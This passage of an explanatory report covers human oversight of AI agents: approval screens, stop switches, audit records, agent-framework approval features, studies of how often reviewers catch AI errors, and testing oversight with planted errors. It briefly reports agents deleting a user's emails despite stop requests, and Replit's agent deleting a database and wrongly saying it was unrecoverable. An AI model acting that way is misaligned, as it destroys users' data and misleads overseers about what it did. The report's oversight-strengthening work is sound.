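The screen should also state what each choice does. Approving sends 180 euros to a named account, which the bank may not be able to recover, and releases a letter to the customer. Rejecting leaves the customer without the money and passes the complaint to an employee. Without this information, "Reject" can look like the cautious choice, even though the bank may be keeping money it owes.

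In this case, the handler needs an option to amend the payment to 120 euros. Amending it makes her partly its author, so the rule against approving one's own request applies to her change. The bank could let handlers reduce an amount alone but require a colleague's approval to increase it or change the receiving account. Without that restriction, a dishonest handler could turn any held refund into a payment to a friend.

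The software also has to notify the agent when a reviewer changes its call. By default, LangChain adds a note that a reviewer replaced the call and that the agent shouldn't repeat the original. In Anthropic's agent toolkit, the model receives the result of an amended call but no notice of the amendment, according to *Handle approvals and user input*. The refund agent might then write to the customer that 180 euros are on the way. Taking the amount in the letter from the payment system would be safer.

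Anthropic notes that the model may try a different approach after a rejection. This is useful in programming, but here it could lead to two refunds of 90 euros. LangChain's default message tells the model not to repeat the call, but this is again only an instruction. The payment program should block any further payment on a rejected complaint until an employee reopens it.

The handler may also want to ask the customer or a colleague something before she decides. The payment stays on hold while she waits for an answer, but asking shouldn't extend the expiry time indefinitely. LangChain's "respond" option is unsuitable for these questions because it passes the reviewer's text to the agent as the result of a successful call. If the handler typed "checking with the branch first", the agent could treat the payment as completed.

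Many approval screens also have a button that approves all similar actions from then on. In the JavaScript version of OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, this approval covers the same tool for the rest of the run, even if the developer saves the run and resumes it later. On the refund screen, a handler who used the button to save time on one case could release a later payment of any amount in the same run. AWS suggests limiting these standing approvals to a specific command or pattern of inputs and excluding riskier operations. The refund bank can leave the button out because its rules already let small refunds through.

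### Stopping the agent

Yue sent her messages to the same model that was deleting her emails. She typed whole sentences, but readers later told her that OpenClaw has a built-in command, plain "stop", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*. Users shouldn't have to guess the right wording to stop an agent that is doing damage.

The refund bank should put the stop switch in the payment program, which should check it before each payment. The switch will then work even if the agent keeps proposing refunds, and it will also block refunds that a handler has already approved. A second check in the mail system should hold the letters. The bank needs these controls for its own protection, even if Article 14 doesn't require them here.

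Some refunds will be half finished when a person presses the stop button. Requests waiting for approval can stay where they are, provided the software won't act on an answer. The program cancels payments it hasn't sent. If it has sent one and received no confirmation, it uses the refund_id to look up the payment's status in the payment system. If a customer already has the letter but not the money, an employee has to check the case and either pay or write again.

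Whoever does this should work from the systems' own records. Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database and told him he couldn't restore it, but he then recovered the data himself. A bank that asked its refund agent which payments had gone out might get an equally confident wrong answer.

Actions are much easier to reverse if engineers plan for it. According to Abdelwahab, Railway used to carry out deletions immediately when a program requested them, but people who used the dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds. After the PocketOS incident, the company extended the 48-hour period to deletions requested by programs. It also recovered PocketOS's data. The refund bank could similarly delay small refunds by an hour. If it pays 1,800 of them evenly over ten hours, at an average of 40 euros, a stop would catch 180 refunds, worth 7,200 euros in total, that would otherwise have gone out. Customers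 would wait an hour longer, which hardly matters for a bank transfer.

The refund agent is in a safe state when no payment or letter can go out, every unfinished refund is on a list with its status, and employees have taken over the incoming complaints. If nobody took over the complaints, a stop on Friday evening would harm customers all weekend, and staff would hesitate to use the stop function. The bank therefore needs enough people who can still settle at least the urgent complaints by hand.

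Every complaints handler on shift and the payments department should be able to stop the payments without asking an engineer or a manager. Stopping the agent by mistake for an hour makes about 200 refunds late, but if the agent is paying everyone double, the bank loses money for as long as a handler has to look for an engineer. A switch that stops payments for only one type of complaint would make the decision even easier.

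Restarting should be harder than stopping. The product owner and the independent risk function should both have to approve it, after somebody has found the cause of the problem. Approvals given before the stop should lapse, because the reviewers may have relied on the same faulty data as the agent.

### The approval record

The program writes one record for each held payment. AWS recommends recording the reviewer's identity, the notification and response times, the operation, the decision and any escalation. In one common AWS design, the approval application submits the answer on the reviewer's behalf, so the workflow's own history may not identify the reviewer, and the application has to add the name. The refund bank needs more fields than these to reconstruct a case.

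| Field | Entry for this refund | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Request and refund_id | Request 88213; complaint 5071, second transfer fee | Whether two records concern the same money |
| Agent, model and instruction version | Refund agent, version 14 | Whether other cases may have the same error |
| Proposed payment and fingerprint | 180 euros to the customer's current account | What the agent asked for |
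| Trigger and its version | Seven-day total of 240 euros; limit of 200 | Why the software held it |
| Saved copy of the screen | Complaint, two charges, earlier refund of 60 euros | What the reviewer could have known |
| Reviewer and authority | The handler's staff number; may approve up to 1,000 euros | Whether she was allowed to decide |
| Times | Notified Friday 16:41; opened Monday 10:06; answered Monday 10:12 | How long the case waited and stayed open |
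| Answer and reason | Amended to 120 euros: "60 already repaid on this fee" | What the review changed |
| Escalation, expiry or stop | None | Whether anything interrupted the process |
| Result | 120 euros paid Monday 10:12, with the payment system's reference | Whether the bank paid what she approved |

The agent must not be able to edit these records, and the reviewer should not be able to either. Corrections should be made in a new entry. Because the records contain customers' financial data, the bank also has to restrict who can read them. It has to do the same for the saved state of a paused agent. OpenAI advises developers not to put secrets in that state unless they want them stored.

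### What agent frameworks provide

The main toolkits for building agents can all pause a tool call. The table compares their documentation, including OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* for its Python toolkit. It also includes the waiting step in Step Functions, AWS's workflow service.

| Framework | How engineers require approval | Answers | Long waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | For each tool, with an optional condition on its inputs | Approve, edit, reject, respond | Saves the state and waits indefinitely |
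| OpenAI | For each tool, or through a function that checks each call | Approve or reject, once or for later calls too | The developer stores the state and reloads it |
| Google | For each tool, or above a threshold | Yes or no, or a structured answer such as a number | Experimental; doesn't work with its database-backed session storage |
| Anthropic | Rules first, then a function that asks about the remaining calls | Allow, allow with changes, deny | Waits indefinitely, or shuts down and resumes later |
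| Microsoft | For each tool | Approve or reject | Ends the run; the answer starts a new one |
| AWS | A workflow step that waits for an answer | Success or failure | Configurable time limit, then escalation |

For the refund bank, the most important difference may be what happens when an engineer forgets to require approval for a tool. LangChain pauses only for tools on the engineer's list, so a forgotten payment tool would run without approval. Anthropic's toolkit and a similar one from the data company Snowflake have safer defaults. Anthropic's requests approval for any call that no rule has already approved. Snowflake's rejects a call that needs permission if the developer hasn't supplied a way to ask for it, according to Snowflake's *Handle approvals and user input*.

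Developers using Anthropic's toolkit can add code that approves calls automatically, but the toolkit still applies rules that deny a call or require the agent to ask first. In OpenAI's toolkit, approval requests go to the same place even when the main agent has passed the task to another agent. This would help if the refund bank later gave the letters to a second agent.

None of this establishes who clicked "approve". Microsoft makes the calling application responsible for getting the approver's answer, and the other toolkits mostly do the same. The bank has to connect its own staff directory, with its limits on who may approve what. It also has to write the fingerprint check, the one-payment rule and the stop switch, because the setting that marks a tool as needing approval doesn't include them.

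A paused request can also outlast the version of the agent that made it. If the bank installs a new version over the weekend and a reviewer answers on Monday, the case may resume with different tools or instructions. OpenAI recommends storing a version number with the saved state so that the matching code can handle it. The bank could avoid much of the problem by paying the refund from the saved request instead of resuming the agent.

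Products for less technical users are starting to include approval steps too. Microsoft's *Enabling makers to require human approval for tool calls* (2026), a roadmap entry from September, describes an approval switch for each tool in Copilot Studio, its product for building agents. The switch works independently of the agent's instructions, and the options include approving for a whole session. Microsoft still listed the feature as in development.

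The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect agents to tools, and many of the tools a bank buys will use it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July version of the specification, states that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a tool call. Applications should also show the inputs before each call, so that the user can notice if data is about to leak. In technical specifications, "should" marks a recommendation and "must" a requirement. The protocol also doesn't prescribe how to involve the user, so a supplier can truthfully advertise a product as MCP-compatible even if it never asks anyone for approval.

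The protocol is stricter about the notes a supplier can attach to describe how a tool behaves. The agent's software must treat these notes as untrusted unless they come from a trusted source. The refund bank therefore shouldn't let a payment tool skip approval just because its supplier has labelled it harmless. The list of available tools can also change, which makes it more important to hold calls to unclassified tools.

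The July version also lets a tool return a request for more input before it finishes. A payment tool could use this to request approval, but the reply would come from the software on the agent's side. The tool would therefore need separate proof that an authorised handler had approved the payment, such as a signature from the approval program over the exact amount and account.

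## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

The bank's approval program can prove that an authorised handler approved an exact amount, but not that she would have noticed a wrong amount. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argued that lawmakers had mostly assumed that reviewers would notice errors. He surveyed 41 policy documents on how people should oversee governments' algorithms, 23 of them laws or bills. In a typical case, a judge sees a risk score and decides whether to release a defendant before trial.

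Green found that most of the research suggested people couldn't reliably do what these policies asked of them. As a result, he found, the policies made flawed algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors blame the official who had signed off on the result. He wanted each agency to justify its algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned form of review works, and to get public approval before using the algorithm. He didn't want governments to abandon human review or ban algorithms.

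Researchers have since run many more experiments on whether people can catch AI errors, including some with AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues, much as Green does, that people who review only an agent's outputs can't reliably catch its errors. The experimental results are more mixed, because the share of errors people catch varies greatly with the kind of error and what the reviewer can see.

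### Measuring automation bias

Automation bias leads to two types of error, according to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*. In a commission error, someone follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an omission error, someone fails to act because the system didn't prompt them. An approval step can catch only errors in what the agent proposes. If the refund agent overlooks signs of fraud in a complaint and proposes nothing unusual, the reviewer won't be asked about fraud.

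To measure the bias, researchers need to know how people perform with correct advice, wrong advice and no advice. Many experiments leave out the no-advice condition. In a well-known example by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

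Those very large differences combine the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of correct advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a study of 223 health professionals that compared the effects of correct and wrong advice with a baseline. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, and wrong advice made them significantly worse than the baseline. Whether advice helps overall therefore depends on how often it is right, which is one reason a catch rate means little without the AI's error rate.

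### Catch rates from 14% to 70%

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent experiment. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the company's coding agent and decide whether to approve its commands. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

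In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it failed the supplied checks, with a comment that exposed the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but violated a requirement or failed in an unusual case.

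In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 non-programming actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action.

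*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) used a model's real mistakes instead of planted ones. In the study, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and a scan, most of them with advice from GPT-4, which is now an old model.

| Experiment | How often the AI was wrong | Share of errors the reviewers stopped |
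|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One planted command per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Silent defects in a third of the tasks, visible failures in another third | 39% of silent defects |
| Yan | 7 of 18 actions | 60%, when people decided on every action |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 20% of diagnoses, when the model gave step-by-step reasoning | About 70%, though rejecting a wrong diagnosis didn't guarantee finding the right one |

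The refund bank assumed a catch rate of 70% in its cost rule, at the top of this range. If the bank's other figures stayed the same, the smallest refund worth reviewing would rise from 214 euros to about 385 euros at a catch rate of 39%, and to about 1,100 euros at 13.6%.

But the four percentages measure different things. Yan's participants read a plain description of each action, so the screen showed them when an action involved reading private messages. They also differed on what was helpful. Of those who decided on every action, 88% approved a call to the airport that nobody had requested, while 21% let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling. Yan counts both as overreach because the task required neither, but some participants presumably found the call helpful.

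The silent defects were harder to spot because nothing on the screen pointed to them. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functionality, yet many seem to have treated a pass as sufficient. Some performed only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect and misinterpreted it. They rarely knew they had missed anything. In 34 of the 43 misses where participants rated their confidence that the solution met all requirements, they chose 4 or 5 out of 5.

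AI errors can still mislead reviewers who have been trained to use AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 such physicians. Their diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, even though they could choose whether to consult the model.

### Biased advice in hiring and lending

Unlike a wrong refund, bias in hiring or lending appears only across many decisions. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened applicants for 16 occupations. In each scenario, they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time.

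According to HR Dive, people's choices matched the AI's recommendations when the bias was moderate and were only slightly less biased than the recommendations when it was severe. Previous experience with hiring made no difference. People who thought poorly of the recommendations resisted them somewhat more, but still followed them in some circumstances.

A 2023 experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre got a more complicated result with professionals. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*) asked 1,411 people working in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some decided alone, some with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some with a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans.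 The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both systems equally often, so the warning evidently didn't make them more sceptical. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. The professionals followed the AI rather little, however, so this doesn't mean they simply obeyed it. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following it.

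Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. This corrects the simplest version of Green's criticism. A reviewer can overrule the AI often and still not correct its bias if she does so in the wrong cases. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women, while those using the generic AI discriminated against them. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias, partly because people overrode it in favour of applicants they already preferred.

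The results of the two experiments may differ because participants had different grounds for their decisions. Wilson and colleagues made the candidates' work histories about equally good, which gave participants little reason to disagree with the AI. In the other experiment, the professionals saw each applicant's income, education and interview score, and had stated their own preferences beforehand.

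### What approval records show

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, and Anthropic suggests that many users click without reading. The approval rate alone doesn't show this, because users who read carefully would also approve most requests if the agent were usually right. The testers' responses to the planted commands are much better evidence, because the testers should have rejected every command.

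The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. A rejected plan isn't necessarily a caught error, since users may have changed their minds, but the rate makes it hard to believe that they are unable to object. When users review a plan, they decide whether it is the right way to do the work, and they probably have a view on that. Deciding whether to allow a single shell command is much less interesting, and they have to do it dozens of times a day.

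Many users avoid permission requests. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off. The 97% figure therefore covers only the requests that people still see.

People also change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. In its earlier study of agents' autonomy, Anthropic found that newer users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of the agent's work between messages from the user.)

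Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening. That's plausible, but not all interruptions are corrections. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Among the company's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the agent made fewer mistakes.

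The August article also compares real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions in which people approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. The share was 2.4% in "auto mode", where a second model checks each action and blocks the risky ones. Users chose the mode themselves, so they may have used manual approval for different work. Anthropic has an interest in the result, because it published the figures to explain why auto mode would become the default.

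That interest is also a reason for some caution about the 13.6%. The testers worked in an environment made for the study, where a dangerous command couldn't damage anything of their own, so they may have cared less than they would at work. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which normally makes people more careful. Willison accepts that constant confirmation requests don't lead to safe behaviour, but points out that the second model still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

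### Why reviewers miss errors

People check less when checking rarely finds anything. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment examined an AI's work closely at first but stopped once it was "doing a good job". In the experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These samples are small, and seeing a visible failure at any earlier point made no overall difference. But if the effect is real, a single success was enough to make people less vigilant, and the refund agent is supposed to succeed 49 times in a row.

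**Volume.** Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Turan's simulation assumed a reviewer who starts out perfect and tires after 50 cases, but these testers missed most of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh. The bank's handlers review 50 cases a day but spend six minutes on each, so their catch rate may not fall as steeply.

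Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the programming tasks in which they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Some of the difference must be time spent fixing the code, so five more minutes on the tasks where they missed the defect wouldn't necessarily have helped them find it. They also spent about 62% of the time not typing when they caught it, compared with 43% when they missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A system that treats pauses in typing as inattention could therefore rate the better reviewers as idle.

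**Persuasive explanations.** Spitzer and colleagues tested three forms of AI advice on radiologists. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw only that diagnosis followed it in 25% to 31% of cases. Those who saw a ranked list of five diagnoses, each with a short justification, followed the wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases. The list was meant to encourage doctors to consider alternatives, as they normally would, but it may have looked as if the model had already done so. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more to an AI when its answer is harder to verify.

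**Skill.** Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no difference. A bank would therefore do better to choose reviewers who know about fees than reviewers who know about agents. Reviewers may also lose these skills if the agent handles all the ordinary cases. One person told Dissanayake and colleagues that her coding skills were "getting rusty" for that reason, but this is only her impression.

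**No reward for objecting.** After the Joint Research Centre's experiment, 13 of the professionals took part in interviews and workshops. They saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. For example, a handler who rejects a refund immediately sees the queue grow, but may never learn that she saved the bank 900 euros.

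### Remedies and what they cost

The clearest success is a trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and inserted serious errors into the advice for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three models from different families. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

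Each case needs three extra model ratings, which cost little compared with a doctor's time. But if the three models share the adviser's mistake, the physician sees a green light next to a wrong answer. The trial tested the traffic light and the general accuracy figure together, so a hospital can't tell from it how well either would work alone.

Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its answer. It is less clear whether the reasoning helped them catch errors, because they followed wrong advice about 30% of the time, much like those who saw no reasoning. The model was right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% compared with 75%), which may explain part of the gain. However, radiologists who saw the reasoning were still more accurate in a regression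 that controlled for whether the model was correct.

Yan found that giving reviewers **fewer requests** isn't enough to cure fatigue. Participants who answered all 18 requests stopped 60% of the actions that went too far. A second group saw only ten requests, because a model had already approved eight harmless actions. Those ten included all seven actions that went too far, but participants still stopped only 54% of them.

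A third group wrote standing rules in advance for four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They saw 10.9 requests on average and stopped only 40% of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant then asked, they approved two thirds of the overreach. That approval rate is partly a selection effect, because people who had chosen "never" didn't get a request, but selection can't explain why the group as a whole did worse. The rules also didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them. Yan added extra people to this group after the original random assignment, which slightly weakens the comparison.

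**Deciding first.** A reviewer could also form her own view before the AI's answer appears. Researchers call designs that make people think in this way "cognitive forcing functions". None of the experiments above tested one, but the hiring study offers indirect support. Its participants chose fairly when they had no AI recommendation, so an answer recorded before they saw one would probably have been fair too, though they might have changed it afterwards. The refund handler would have to work out each refund herself, so the agent would save her much less time.

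Yan's figures allow a rough estimate of what a second reviewer would add. If two participants from the group that answered every request decided independently, and either could block an action, they would together stop about 80% of the overreach instead of 60%. The share of needed actions that were completed would fall from 94% to about 89%, and the labour would double. Errors that appeal to most reviewers would usually still get through, since about 78% of such pairs would approve the airport call. A second reviewer who knows that someone has already checked may also look less carefully.

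Two different kinds of reviewer can complement each other better than two of the same kind, but not always. The classifier that checks actions in Anthropic's auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, and human testers stopped only six that it had allowed. Adding a person would therefore have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, at least for commands that were clearly dangerous whatever the user intended.

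**Feedback and preparation.** Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, but everyone got the feedback, so practice could account for some of the increase. Their confidence hardly changed. In the hiring study, people who first took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations (here between race and status), were 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. The test takes only a few minutes, but the study didn't show that the effect lasts until the following week.

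### Where human review helps

Reviewers in some of these experiments caught 60% or 70% of errors. That is a real safeguard when the errors are serious, though critics are right that human review guarantees very little. Yan's first group stopped most of the overreach and still let 94% of the necessary actions through, taking about eight seconds per action. The radiologists who saw the model's reasoning rejected about 70% of its wrong diagnoses and were more accurate overall than colleagues who worked without AI.

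These reviewers could all compare the AI's answer with something that didn't come from the AI. Radiologists had the scan, Yan's participants knew what the user had asked for, and programmers who rejected a plan knew what they wanted to build. They could also find the error in what they were looking at. People looking for silent defects had the requirements to compare against, but they had to think of the right test before they could see that anything was wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants readily recognised faulty code when a check failed visibly. Spending money on checks that turn silent errors into visible ones may therefore be more effective than asking reviewers to concentrate harder.

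The refund bank's approval screen fits this pattern fairly well, because the handler can find a double payment in the bank's own records. The screen would help less with a misread fee schedule, because the handler would need to know the correct fee. It would help least with a refund that looks entirely right but is based on a false complaint.

Green's other concern, that weak review makes bad systems look safe, is harder to test because no experiment here followed an agency through the decision to buy an algorithm. But the findings on confidence support it for individuals. Yan's three groups all reported a high sense of control, including the one that stopped only 40% of the overreach. If reviewers can't tell they are missing errors, their managers can't find out by asking them. In that case, Green's demand for evidence about the particular arrangement looks more reasonable than either trusting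 human review or dismissing it in general.

Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Based on its own figures, they should probably do so before they have responded to fifty other requests.

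## Testing human oversight before release and proving it afterwards

In published experiments, reviewers stopped between 14% and 70% of AI errors, so the refund bank has to measure its own reviewers' catch rate before the agent goes live rather than rely on a figure from another study.

The bank needs to test the real handlers on the real screen, with a normal day's queue. If it tests the software and the handlers separately, both tests could go well and the approval step could still fail. Engineers might confirm that the program holds a 200-euro refund, while a trainer gives the handlers printed cases and marks their answers. If the printed cases list every earlier refund but the real screen shows only the latest three, handlers who found every double payment on paper will miss some at work. They may also have taken ten minutes over each printed case, when a working day allows six.

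### Four conditions for release

The figures in the table are placeholders, but the bank should fix its own before the test starts.

| What the bank tests | How | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 200 planted errors among ordinary refunds, at the normal workload | Handlers stop at least 153 errors and reject at most 2% of the correct refunds |
| Time to decision | The same run, including one day with 300 held refunds | Handlers answer 95% of requests within four working hours |
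| No answer | 50 requests that everyone ignores, with a server restart halfway through | All 50 go to a team leader after four working hours and expire after two working days; no payment or refusal letter goes out |
| Time to a safe state | A fault that starts without warning during a shift | Payments and letters stop within ten minutes; within an hour, employees have a complete list of unfinished refunds and have taken over new complaints |

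The limit on wrong rejections is necessary because a handler who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate. The bank has to test the first two conditions in the same run, or handlers could work slowly for one test and hurry through the other. The bank will probably fail the second condition at first, since four handlers can review only 200 refunds a day. It would then have to find more reviewers, accept longer waits or give the agent fewer complaints.

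The ten minutes come from a rough calculation. The agent pays out about 7,200 euros an hour in small refunds. If it starts paying everyone double, the bank loses 120 euros a minute, or 1,200 euros in ten minutes. The engineers have to start the clock when the fault starts, not when somebody presses the stop button, because the time it takes anyone to notice may be most of the delay.

### Planting errors

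To counter automation bias, the Spanish agency AESIA recommends a "forced error" test mode that uses seeded errors, which are known mistakes that testers place among real cases. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it before release and in training, with cases like those in live use. In AESIA's insulin pump example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice the problem, mark the proposal as wrong and give the correct dose.

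Asking for the correct dose makes the test stricter. A handler who rejects a 180-euro refund because something looks odd has stopped the error, but she hasn't worked out that the bank owes 120 euros. The bank should record whether she stopped the error and whether she found the correct amount.

If the supplier of the refund agent offers no such mode, the bank can build much of it. Testers can take closed complaints with known correct answers and hide one fact from the agent, such as an earlier refund by phone. The agent then makes a mistake and writes its usual explanation, while the handler's screen still shows the earlier refund. If the testers typed in a wrong amount instead, the explanation wouldn't match it, and handlers might notice the mismatch without checking the refund.

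Handlers may still learn to recognise planted cases, perhaps because the complaints have old dates or the testers reuse a few tricks. The catch rate would then measure how well they spot a test. Testers can check for this by also planting some correct refunds, prepared in the same way. If handlers reject these more often than ordinary correct refunds, they are probably reacting to how test cases look.

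Testing at a realistic error rate is expensive. If one refund in ten contains a planted error, 200 errors require 2,000 reviews, which take one person 40 days and cost 10,000 euros at 250 euros a day. At the agent's assumed error rate of 2%, the same 200 errors would require 10,000 reviews and cost 50,000 euros. But in the cheaper test a handler sees about one error an hour, compared with one a day in real work, so she will probably be more alert. The bank could run a small part of the test at the realistic rate to see whether performance drops noticeably.

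AESIA restricts forced errors to test environments because a deliberate error in live use could cause a real one. This is clearly right for insulin, but for refunds it would leave the bank with little idea of its handlers' catch rate after release. In a month with 4,000 held refunds, the agent would make about 80 errors, and handlers who catch 70% of them would miss 24. A careful recheck of 400 approved refunds would find two or three of the missed errors, or about four if the catch rate had fallen to 50%. That difference is too small to show that the rate had fallen.

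The bank therefore has a good reason to keep planting a few refunds for invented customers in the live queue. The payment program needs a list of these refunds, hidden from the handlers and the agent, and must refuse to pay them even if a handler approves them. The mail system needs a similar block. Engineers should test both blocks before anyone plants the first case, and leave planted cases out of the ordinary statistics. The bank should also tell handlers that it plants cases. Some may become more careful, which is welcome as long as the planting continues.

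### What 42 out of 60 can show

Suppose the bank tries a smaller test first, and handlers catch 42 of 60 planted errors. That is 70%, the rate the bank assumed when it set its refund limit. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of true catch rates reasonably compatible with this result, runs from about 57% to 80%. The bank therefore can't tell from this test whether the handlers meet a 70% minimum.

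For the whole interval to lie above 70%, they would have to catch 49 of the 60. Even a team whose true catch rate was 80% would do this less than half the time. With 200 planted errors, catching 153 is enough, and the same team would pass about nine times in ten. A bank that uses the small test will fail many good teams and be tempted to let them retake it until they pass, which also gives poor teams more chances. The bank should decide in advance how many attempts to allow.

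The overall catch rate also depends on which errors the testers planted. Suppose 40 of the 60 were double payments, of which handlers caught 36, and 20 were misread fee schedules, of which they caught six. If four in five of the agent's real errors are misread fee schedules, the catch rate in practice will be about 42%. The bank should match the planted errors to the mistakes it saw in the pilot and report the catch rate for each type separately.

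Fifteen planted errors per handler are too few to rank the handlers reliably. If the lowest scorer of four caught seven, the confidence interval for her catch rate would run from about 25% to 70%, so her score could reflect a need for training or just bad luck.

Stop drills need a different calculation because the bank hopes to see no failures. If the stop function failed 1% of the time, the chance of 300 successes in 300 drills would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%. So 300 drills without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of drills gives nearly the same upper limit. One failure in 300 drills raises that limit to about 1.6%. After engineers repair the fault, the count starts again because the earlier drills tested different software.

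Most of the 300 drills will have to run automatically. A script can start payments in a test environment overnight, trigger the stop and compare the results with the payment system's records. It can't test whether a new handler working on a Friday evening knows where the switch is. The bank might hold 12 unannounced drills a year with people, but 12 successes rule out only failure rates above about 22%. The bank should report the two kinds of drill separately, rather than as 312 successful drills.

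### Utah's acne prescriptions

A staged release lets a firm collect evidence while people still check everything. In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health, a digital health company, prescribes acne treatments. Patients upload photos of their faces, and the AI chooses from a short list of low-risk creams and other skin treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026, Becker's Hospital Review) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

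Reaching 100 patients is not by itself a good reason to reduce oversight, because the AI could reach that number while performing badly. Utah also requires evidence of performance and does not advance pilots on a schedule. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company can apply to leave the first stage only after physicians and the AI have agreed in at least 95% of cases. The AI must also have missed no "hard stops", the rules that block or hand over patients such as minors and pregnant women.

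The published accounts are not fully consistent. The state requires two physicians to approve each prescription in the first stage, and describes the third stage as a monthly audit of at least 10% of prescriptions. It wants evidence from "hundreds of cases", which 100 patients can hardly supply. The company's chief medical adviser told the local news outlet KSL that the second stage covers roughly 500 further patients (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). The signed contract, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), at least makes the company's safety protocol binding and requires all parties to sign any change to it.

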